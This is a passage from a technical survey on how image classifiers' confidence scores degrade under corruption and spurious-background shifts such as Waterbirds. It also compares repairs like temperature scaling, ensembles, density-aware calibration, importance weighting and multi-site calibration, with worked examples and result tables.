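A rise in ECE does not show whether the confidence score has also become worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Suppose two classifiers each get 60 of 100 corrupted photographs right, and both give 95% confidence to 60 predictions and 80% to the other 40.

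| Classifier | Right at 95% confidence | Right at 80% confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.114 | 0.060 | 0.294 |
| Second | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.330 |

Both classifiers have the same ECE, but only the first one's scores help a user find the errors. An engineer could use labelled corrupted photographs to correct those scores to 80% and 30%, and a user could then accept the 80% group and check the 30% group. The second classifier's corrected score would be 60% for every photograph, so a user would need other information, perhaps an explanation, to decide which ones to check.

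The reliability and resolution columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score:

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across confidence levels, so lower is better. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across those levels, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs, and is 0.24 for both classifiers here.

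Ovadia and colleagues used a version of this split that covers the probabilities of all the classes. In the advertisement test, most of the increase in the Brier score came from worse reliability. Ensembles had better reliability than the other methods over most of the range of corruption, but they lost resolution, the ability to separate the cases, faster.

Medical images can show the same pattern. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested image encoders, networks that turn an image into numerical features for a classifier. On corrupted images of skin lesions, two encoders still separated the classes well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Across 43 combinations, the loss of calibration and the loss of class separation had a correlation of only 0.63. However, separating the classes is not quite the same as separating right predictions from wrong ones.

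In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) examined how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. They let a classifier answer only when its confidence was above a threshold, and compared its accuracy with what it would be if every right answer ranked above every wrong one. On familiar photographs, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but barely reduced the shortfall from this ideal. Ensembles, which can reorder the predictions, reduced it most. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the shortfall grew with the strength of the corruption.

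The shortfall can grow even if the ranking doesn't get worse. Suppose a threshold always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. At 95% overall accuracy, 98.3% of the accepted answers are right, which is 1.7 points below the ideal. At 60% overall accuracy, only 81.8% are right, which is 9.1 points below the ideal, even though the score separates right from wrong as well as before. The accepted answers are less trustworthy for a user who relies on a fixed threshold, whether or not the ranking got worse.

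### Newer image models

The 2019 results come from older networks, and some later models behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) repeated the ImageNet test with six models and 19 kinds of corruption. The established designs, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer, became more overconfident as the corruption grew. The newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their ECE fell as the corruption grew.

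Corruption also raised the newer models' confidence relative to their accuracy, as Ovadia and colleagues had found before. The newer models had been underconfident, so this at first lowered their ECE. Their answers did not become more dependable, because their accuracy also fell.

Recalibration can remove this protection. Temperature scaling corrects an underconfident model by raising its scores, which may then be too high on corrupted images. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth corruption strength and by 0.034 at the fifth.

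*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports a larger effect in a Vision Transformer. The table gives the ECE on ordinary photographs and at the strongest level of corruption for that model and an older design, WideResNet, trained on the 100-class version of CIFAR.

| Model | Correction | Ordinary photographs | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | None | 0.058 | 0.028 |
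| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 |

WideResNet follows the 2019 pattern closely. The Vision Transformer became better calibrated under corruption without a correction, but a model of the same design and size became worse calibrated in tests by Hekler and colleagues. The two teams may have used versions with different training. If so, an engineer cannot predict from the design alone what will happen to the score.

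Another result from Hekler and colleagues suggests that training matters more than design. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They attribute the earlier robustness to extensive pretraining on images similar to those in ImageNet. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found a similar problem in general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. As image corruption increased, the confidence stated by GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini became less accurate on harder questions.

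## Waterbirds: confidence that comes from the background

The corruption tests did not cover photographs in which the object is clear but the background doesn't match the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

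A standard network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were as common as in training, but 60.0% on the combination it did worst on.

Such a network may also label a boat on water "waterbird" with high confidence, because it has learned to use water as evidence for that class and nothing in the picture is strong evidence for "landbird".

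### Rejecting pictures without birds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) use the boat as an illustration in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but they tested their networks on pictures of land and water with no birds in them. They call these pictures spurious OOD inputs because they contain the spurious feature but nothing from either class. For comparison, they used pictures of house numbers and two collections of scenes, iSUN and LSUN, which have neither the birds nor the training backgrounds.

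They trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds, in which a share $r$ of waterbirds appeared on water and the same share of landbirds appeared on land. At $r = 0.5$, the background carries no information about the type of bird.

An OOD detector gives each image a score and accepts those above a threshold. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary test images, so lower is better. In the earlier test by Hein and colleagues, the FPR95 for house numbers was 78%.

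The main detector was the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. The table shows its FPR95, averaged over four training runs, and the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Correlation $r$ | Landscapes | iSUN | LSUN | House numbers | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% | 96.9% |
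| 0.7 | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% | 94.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the problem. The landscapes were the hardest to reject at every correlation. However, 60% of them passed even when the background was uninformative, probably because they resemble most of the area of a training image. The rise to 74% is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs (12 to 13 points). The correlation had a clearer effect on the other pictures, whose average FPR95 rose from 19% to 51%.

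The predicted labels are more direct evidence that the networks used the background. On average, they labelled 94% of the water landscapes "waterbird" and 81% of the land landscapes "landbird".

Ming and colleagues then compared five detectors at $r = 0.7$:

| Detector | What it measures | Landscapes | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Highest softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
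| ODIN | Confidence after temperature scaling and a small change to the input | 77.3% | 34.1% |
| Energy | Overall size of the logits | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the training classes in the network's internal representation | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram | Whether internal features occur together as they did in training | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The last two detectors, which use the network's internal features, rejected nearly all the unrelated pictures but still accepted most of the landscapes. The same problem appeared with faces. In a dataset where most grey-haired people were men, networks trained to recognise grey hair labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair", and all five detectors accepted more than 70% of them.

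### One valid and one spurious feature

A simple linear classifier shows how a background alone can produce high confidence. Let $y = 1$ for a waterbird and $y = -1$ for a landbird, with both equally common. Let $v$ be a valid feature, such as the shape of the bird's feet, and $s$ a spurious one, such as how much water is visible. Following Ming and colleagues, assume that each is normally distributed, with means $y\mu_v$ and $y\mu_s$ and variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$, and that they are independent once the type of bird is known. Bayes' rule then gives

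$$\log \frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid v, s)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid v, s)} = \frac{2\mu_v}{\sigma_v^2}\, v + \frac{2\mu_s}{\sigma_s^2}\, s.$$

The weight on each feature depends only on how reliably that feature predicted the label in training. If both means are 1, and the variance is 1 for the bird feature $v$ and 0.5 for the background feature $s$, the bird gets a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 4.

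| Photograph | $v$ | $s$ | Log odds | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 6 | Waterbird | 99.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −2 | Landbird | 88% |
| Boat on water | 0 | 1 | 4 | Waterbird | 98% |
| Boat on open sea | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | Waterbird | 99.8% |

With $v = 0$, the classifier reaches confidence $c$ in "waterbird" when

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4} \log \frac{c}{1 - c},$$

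which is 1.15 for 99% and 1.73 for 99.9%. Ming and colleagues' theorem is the general version of this calculation. For any confidence below 100%, there is an input that reaches it with the spurious feature alone.

The theorem doesn't show how common such inputs are. In this example, though, ordinary backgrounds are enough to produce high confidence. A threshold of about 72% confidence accepts 95% of the bird photographs. It also accepts about 90% of pictures without birds, if those pictures have $v = 0$ and the same backgrounds as in training. By contrast, the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about inputs far outside the training data.

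Collecting photographs from several places may not solve the problem. Suppose waves predict waterbirds at the coast and reeds predict them equally well at lakes. Neither feature works at both sites, but their sum does, so a model trained to find a rule that works everywhere could still rely on the background. Ming and colleagues prove that such a combination exists whenever there are no more sites than background features and the sites' average backgrounds are linearly independent. They also tried five training methods designed to reduce reliance on the environment. At $r = 0.7$, these lowered the FPR95 on landscapes from 74.2% to between 70.8% and 73.8%, well within the variation between runs.

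### Answering only when confident

A waterbird on land has a valid label, so an OOD detector should accept it. To catch the classifier's mistakes on such birds, a user might instead ignore any answer with low confidence. This is called selective classification, and the share of inputs whose answers are kept is called coverage.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested selective classification on five datasets with known spurious features. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group often rose little or not at all. In hair-colour classification, accuracy fell on the worst group, typically blond men. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

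Accuracy on the worst group did improve on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, it rose from 65% to 75%. Accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points.

Abstaining on low-confidence answers can lower a group's accuracy when the model is more confident in its errors on that group than in its right answers. Jones and colleagues measure confidence on a scale that starts at zero and define an answer's margin as its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. They prove that if a group's margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a fairly mild condition on its shape, raising the confidence threshold increases the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and decreases it when it starts below.

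For example, suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model withholds every answer with confidence below 1. Accuracy rises from 90% to 98% in one group but falls from 40% to 32% in another.

Jones and colleagues also calculated how well a model would do if it gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but withheld answers without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse than this on the worst groups. Training models to minimise the loss on the worst group, a method called group DRO, narrowed the gap, and accuracy on the worst groups then rose consistently as the models withheld more answers. However, group DRO requires someone to label the spurious feature in the training images, and it was one of the five methods that barely improved the rejection of landscapes.

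Models that have never seen the Waterbirds training set can have the same problem. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested SigLIP and two versions of CLIP, all of which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They set thresholds so that the models answered about 80% of cases. With a score based on the gap between the top two logits, which ranks Waterbirds images exactly as softmax confidence does, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points fewer cases in the least-answered group than overall. Putting the same bird on a different background changed the score.

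Using the highest logit instead reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate among answered cases by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On another dataset, with 60 object categories in six settings, the same change increased errors in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The score that works better on Waterbirds therefore may not work better elsewhere.

Separate thresholds can help if the engineer knows that the background matters. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied prediction sets, which list every label a model scores as plausible and should include the right one 90% of the time. With a single threshold for including labels, one model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each combination of bird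 and background raised the share for the worst group by up to 34.5 percentage points across the models tested, without retraining.

### What an attribution could add

In the linear example, the boat on open sea and the waterbird on water both get 99.8% confidence, so no adjustment of the score can separate them. A feature attribution that multiplies each feature by its weight can separate them, because it gives the waterbird 2 points from the bird and 4 from the background, and the boat 0 and 6. The score is therefore insufficient in the sense defined earlier.

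Waterbirds is the most favourable setting for explanations because the feature that causes the error also raises the confidence. Blur often lowers confidence, even if not by enough, but a watery background makes the classifier more confident whether or not there is a bird. A heat map centred on the water could reveal this.

Even here, the benefit depends on the user. A heat map adds little for someone who can see that the boat isn't a bird. Before the model goes into use, an engineer could learn from heat maps centred on the water in correctly labelled photographs that the model may make errors on other backgrounds. But a user who rejected every prediction that relied mostly on the background would also reject the typical waterbird on water, because two thirds of its log odds come from the background.

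The example is also an easy test for explanations. The model is linear, so its attributions are exact, whereas those for a deep network may not be faithful. The user also already knows that the background is suspect. It is a harder question whether people or automated methods can find a spurious feature that nobody has identified beforehand.

### Better detectors

A better detector might reject the boat without any explanation. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose one called SPROD. It uses the internal features of a network that has already been trained on other images, and builds its reference points in three steps:

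1. It averages the features of each class's training images to get one prototype per class.
2. It assigns every training image to the nearest prototype and splits each class into images that this classifies correctly and images that it confuses with another class. Each part gets its own prototype. Waterbirds on land may end up in the second part because they resemble landbirds on land.
3. It reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recalculates the averages.

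SPROD then rejects new pictures that are too far from every prototype. It needs neither background labels nor examples of OOD inputs. The table shows the FPR95 of SPROD, the confidence score, and a simpler detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images. All three use a ResNet-50 network, and all the OOD inputs share spurious features with the training data.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Confidence score | Nearest images | SPROD |
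|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, $r = 0.9$ | Landscapes | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Bald men | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars (type of car) | Scenes with a related object but no car | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Animals of other species | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Spurious features without the object | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Average | | 88.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

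On Waterbirds, SPROD nearly eliminates the failure that made explanations look useful. The simpler detector does almost as well, so most of the improvement comes from measuring distance rather than refining the prototypes. When Zohrabi and colleagues converted SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities, detection became much worse. Softmax depends only on the differences between distances, so a picture at distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes gets the same 88% confidence as one at distances 11 and 13, even though the second is far from both.

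Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for methods that use internal features. This may partly explain why Ming and colleagues, who fine-tuned their networks, got weaker results from those methods.

Explanations could help more in the other rows. SPROD accepted nearly all the bald men and 58% of the ImageNet pictures, which come from the collection by Neuhaus and colleagues that includes bird feeders without hummingbirds. The best detector on those pictures accepted 52.6%. Zohrabi and colleagues did not test whether heat maps would help people catch the pictures that detectors wrongly accepted. Engineers can also build detectors that use attributions directly.

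Even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag a waterbird on land that the classifier calls a landbird, because the picture belongs to one of the classes. For that error, a fair test would compare an explanation with thresholds that take the background into account.

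## Repairing the score: 420 image classifiers under natural shifts

If engineers could make confidence scores accurate again after a shift, there would be fewer errors that only explanations could reveal. Temperature scaling and ensembles partly achieved this on corrupted photographs, but results on artificial corruptions may not hold for natural shifts, such as a new hospital or scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 image classifiers and tested a range of methods for repairing the scores on eight tasks.

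| Task | Classes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |
| Wildlife in automatic cameras | 182 | Some locations | Other locations |
| Objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches |
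| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner | Mostly other scanners |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | US patients | French and Indian patients |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

Some repairs change the training loss. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right class from 100% to a slightly smaller value, which was 97.5% for the two-class tasks. Entropy regularisation penalises the model for concentrating its probability on one class. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently.

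Before recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved the ECE compared with the usual loss. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, none of the special losses consistently beat the usual one.

### Adding unrelated pictures

For a single model, the best way to recalibrate was to include pictures that had nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns, even for mammograms and X-rays. The procedure has three steps:

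1. Add texture pictures to the held-out familiar examples, about one for every ten.
2. Give each texture a label that spreads the probability equally over all the classes.
3. Fit the temperature, or another correction, to the combined set.

In the earlier two-class example, the logits on familiar photographs differed by 4, and 90% of the predictions were right. If the logits also differ by 4 on textures, adding one texture for every ten photographs raises the best temperature from 1.8 to 2.2. Confidence on blurred photographs, whose logits differ by 3, then drops from 84% to 80%, which is closer to the accuracy of 65%. But confidence on familiar photographs is now 86%, below the 90% accuracy.

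The experiments showed both effects. Recalibration with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight datasets, but on five of them this involved a trade-off with calibration on familiar data. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a more elaborate method designed for such shifts. The benefit from the textures was statistically significant, but the differences among the methods that used them were not.

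The textures contain no information about how accurate a model will be at a new hospital. They lower the model's confidence in general, which helps if the shift would otherwise leave it overconfident.

### Ensembles and foundation models

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of randomly chosen groups of three models. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever recalibration method was used. Recalibrating each member before averaging worked best on shifted data, while recalibrating the finished ensemble worked better on familiar data. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence, and then fitting a temperature to familiar data partly reverses this.

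Textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration, both on familiar data and under shift. Ensembling and textures each lower confidence, and together they may lower it too much.

The largest improvement came from foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large image collections. The researchers fine-tuned four of them for each task, plus a fifth for the medical tasks. The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even when the models trained from scratch had energy-based calibration. Recalibration with textures still helped, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets.

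Model size does not explain the advantage, since calibration tended to worsen with size among models trained from scratch, and a pretrained network did better than one of the same design without pretraining. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had found that larger models were better calibrated under shift, but they studied the leading models of the time, which differed in more than size.

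More recent work has improved the fine-tuning itself. *M-PFT* (2026) tested models that match images with text, using four natural variations of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks. The average ECE on the classes used in fine-tuning was 0.039 before fine-tuning, 0.030 after standard fine-tuning and 0.020 with a new method. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* proposes a training method that uses a network's uncertainty early in training as a reference. This method gave a lower ECE than most alternatives at every strength of corruption on CIFAR-10.

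Reducing overconfidence under shift can still worsen calibration on familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks for satellite and aerial images without fine-tuning them. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, gave similar accuracy and the least overconfidence under shift, but a higher ECE on ordinary images.

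### A different temperature for each input

A single temperature treats all inputs alike, whether or not they resemble the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, proposed density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their internal features at several layers.
2. For a new image $x$, find the distance $s_l$ at each layer $l$ to its $k$-th nearest training image. For CIFAR-10, $k$ is 50.
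3. Combine the distances into a temperature, $T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l$, where no $w_l$ is negative.
4. Divide the image's logits by $T(x)$. Another recalibration method can then adjust the result.

An engineer fits the weights $w_l$ to held-out familiar data, so the method needs no examples of the shift.

For example, suppose there is one layer and $T(x) = 1 + 2s$. A two-class model gives one image 98% confidence (a logit difference of 4) and another 95% (a difference of 3). If the first is far from the training images, with $s = 1$, its temperature is 3 and its confidence falls to 79%. If the second is close, with $s = 0.4$, its temperature is 1.8 and its confidence falls to 84%. The second image now ranks higher, whereas using a single temperature for both would have kept the original order.

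Tomani and colleagues tested the method on corrupted photographs. The table shows the ECE averaged over all types and strengths of corruption, including none.

| Data and network | No correction | One temperature | Density-aware, then one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
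| ImageNet, Xception | 0.305 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

For most of these networks, scaling with a single temperature produced most of the improvement. Results were less consistent on natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues found that density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, had little effect on several other datasets, and made some methods worse on tissue slides.

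Distance is useful only if predictions become less reliable as it grows. An image of a waterbird on land may be close to training images of landbirds on land, so it could get a low temperature, and the wrong label could keep its high confidence. A heat map centred on the land might reveal the problem.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the temperature for each object that a 3D detector finds, according to how unusual the object's features are.

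### Importance weighting

A hospital often has many new scans before anyone has labelled them. Importance weighting uses these scans to decide how much each old labelled example should count when fitting a temperature. The weight of an example is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where the two densities measure how common inputs like $x$ are in the new and old data. If 20% of the old photographs and 80% of the new ones were taken at night, each old night photograph gets a weight of 4 and each daytime one a weight of 0.25.

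With complex inputs, the engineer has to estimate the ratio. A common approach, described in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025), is to train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives $x$ a probability $d$ of being new, the estimated weight is $d/(1-d)$.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two conditions for the method to work. The change must be a covariate shift, and the old data must cover every kind of input found in the new data. For example, if all the labelled photographs were taken in the daytime, weighting them cannot show how accurate the model is at night.

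Even when both conditions hold, a few examples may carry nearly all the weight. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the effective number of examples as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)^2] - 1.$$

If a single normally distributed feature shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, the effective number of examples falls from $m$ to $m e^{-\mu^2}$. For 1,000 examples, the effective number is about 368 after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and 2 after two and a half.

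Salvador and colleagues compared two importance-weighting methods, CPCS and TransCal, with simpler corrections. The first two columns of the table show the ECE of an ImageNet-trained network on newly collected photographs and on sketches. The third averages ECE over 12 shifts in Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product pictures.

| Correction | New photographs | Sketches | Office-Home |
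|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| CPCS | 0.053 | 0.388 | 0.139 |
| TransCal | 0.123 | 0.522 | 0.113 |
| Matched corruption | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.143 |

On sketches, importance weighting did much worse than no correction. The network had learned only from photographs, so its features for sketches were probably too different from those for photographs to give reliable weights. The Office-Home models had also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, using a technique that makes the features of the two styles more alike. TransCal gave the lowest average ECE for these models.

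The last row is Salvador and colleagues' own method. They pixelated held-out photographs at five strengths and fitted a temperature to each set and to the originals. For new images, they used the temperature from the set with the closest average confidence. This works if confidence falls with accuracy as it does on pixelated photographs. A watery background can keep confidence high on wrong answers, so the method could choose a temperature that is too low.

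Importance weighting can work well when the weights are accurate. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on robot movement data with a controlled shift, using prediction ranges that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Under the strongest shift, the uncorrected ranges contained it only 55.0% of the time. Estimated weights raised this to 90.9%, compared with 91.0% for the true weights.

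Calibration may not require matching the old and new inputs so completely. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift, calibration stays the same if and only if predictions with each score are equally reliable on average in both datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[q(X) \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[q(X) \mid S = s].$$

Here $q(x)$ is again the true probability that the prediction for $x$ is right. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 80% to some sharp photographs and some blurred ones, and it classifies 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones correctly. The score is calibrated if two thirds of these photographs are sharp. If only one third are sharp at a new site, accuracy at that score falls to 70%. The score stays calibrated under other changes in the photographs if their average $q(x)$ remains 80%.

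Dong and colleagues add an output layer that estimates the true probabilities and train the model to satisfy this condition. The layer learns from old labels, so it could make the same mistakes on new inputs as the original score.

### Which repairs can reorder predictions

Several of these repairs mainly raise or lower the general level of confidence, so they do little to help a user find errors.

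| Repair | Can it reorder predictions by confidence? | What it needs besides labelled familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Not with two classes; somewhat with more | Nothing |
| One temperature, fitted with textures | Same | Unrelated pictures |
| One temperature, fitted with importance weights | Same | Unlabelled new inputs |
| One temperature, from matched corruption | Same | Unlabelled new inputs and a suitable corruption |
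| Density-aware calibration | Yes | Stored features of training images |
| Energy-based calibration | Yes | Unrelated pictures |
| Ensemble | Yes | Several trained networks |
| Different training loss | Yes | Retraining |
| Fine-tuned foundation model | Yes | A suitable pretrained network |

A calibration method that changes how confidence scores rank images does not necessarily improve the ranking. Tomani and colleagues tested how well confidence separated ImageNet photographs from pictures of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Density-aware calibration raised the AUROC of a temperature-scaled network from 0.849 to only 0.855, although it reduced the same network's ECE on corrupted photographs by more than a quarter.

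### Calibration at several sites

A temperature that works at one hospital may be wrong at the next. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) studies what calibration across several sites can reveal about a classifier. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of such patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The probability may be right on average, but the difference suggests that the classifier relies on a feature whose meaning varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

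The linear bird classifier from the Waterbirds example shows how this happens. Its log odds for "waterbird" are $L = 2v + 4s$, where $v$ describes the bird and $s$ the background. Suppose that at site $i$ the background feature averages $\mu_i$ for waterbirds and $-\mu_i$ for landbirds, while everything else stays the same. Then $L$ has mean $m_i = 2 + 4\mu_i$ for waterbirds, $-m_i$ for landbirds, and variance 12 for both. By Bayes' rule, the true log odds are

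$$\frac{2m_i}{12}\,L.$$

At the original site, $\mu_i = 1$, so the true log odds equal $L$ and the classifier is calibrated. Where $\mu_i = 0.5$, only 81% of predictions made with 90% confidence are right. This drops to 68% where the background is uninformative ($\mu_i = 0$) and 32% where the association is reversed ($\mu_i = -1$). Temperatures of 1.5 and 3 would calibrate the classifier at the sites with $\mu_i = 0.5$ and $\mu_i = 0$, respectively, but no positive temperature would calibrate it where $\mu_i = -1$. A classifier with log odds of $2v$ would be calibrated at all four sites.

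Could some other weights $a$ on the bird and $b$ on the background also be calibrated everywhere? If the background's variance $\sigma_i^2$ can differ between sites too, calibration at site $i$ requires

$$2(a\mu_v + b\mu_i) = a^2\sigma_v^2 + b^2\sigma_i^2.$$

When $b$ is not zero, this becomes

$$2\mu_i - b\sigma_i^2 = \frac{a^2\sigma_v^2 - 2a\mu_v}{b}.$$

The right-hand side is the same at every site, so the left-hand side must be too. With two sites, a nonzero $b$ may satisfy this by coincidence, but a third site will generally rule that out, leaving only $b = 0$.

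Wald and colleagues prove a general version for any number $d$ of spurious features. It assumes the following:

- The classifier is linear, and the features are normally distributed within each class.
- The classes are equally common at every site, in the sense that each class has the same frequency everywhere.
- The valid features have the same distribution within each class at every site, while the means and covariances of the spurious ones vary.
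- There are more than $2d$ sites, and they are in "general position", which excludes special coincidences among their means and covariances.
- The classifier is perfectly calibrated at each site, with no sampling error.

Under these conditions, the classifier gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and stays calibrated at any new site of the same kind, so repairing calibration across sites and removing spurious features are the same task.

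This is true only if a single classifier is calibrated at all the sites. An engineer who fitted a separate temperature at each hospital could correct the scores there while the model kept using the technicians' marks. A classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of illness would also meet the conditions, so the engineer must also require accuracy. A model with 100 spurious features would need more than 200 sites, which may be hard to obtain.

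Wald and colleagues also tried the idea on neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. In one test, a digit's colour predicted its label in training, but they reversed the association in the test data. Across about 300 models, average ECE at the training sites correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the reversed data.

They then added a penalty for calibration error at each training site. Accuracy in classifying land use from satellite images rose from 32.6% to 44.2% in the worst unseen region. Accuracy in detecting tumours at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original models' accuracy varied widely between training runs. These tests measured accuracy, not calibration, on new data, and the researchers expect the method to fail in some cases.

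Comparing calibration across sites could therefore reveal some of what an explanation would. If predictions with the same confidence score are 85% accurate at one hospital and 95% accurate at another, an engineer learns that the model may rely on an unstable feature without looking at a heat map. But the comparison does not identify the feature, and it requires labelled data from both hospitals.

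*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies a related approach that corrects a model's scores for many overlapping groups. The correction can carry over to a new population without data from it, as long as the shift resembles differences between the groups already covered.

### What a repair requires

Simply pooling data from several sites does not help much. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to 76 versions of ImageNet, each with a different type or strength of corruption. The scores were well calibrated on the mixture but not on individual versions. Their alternative predicts a suitable temperature for each version, but it relies on the available sites resembling those where the model is later used.

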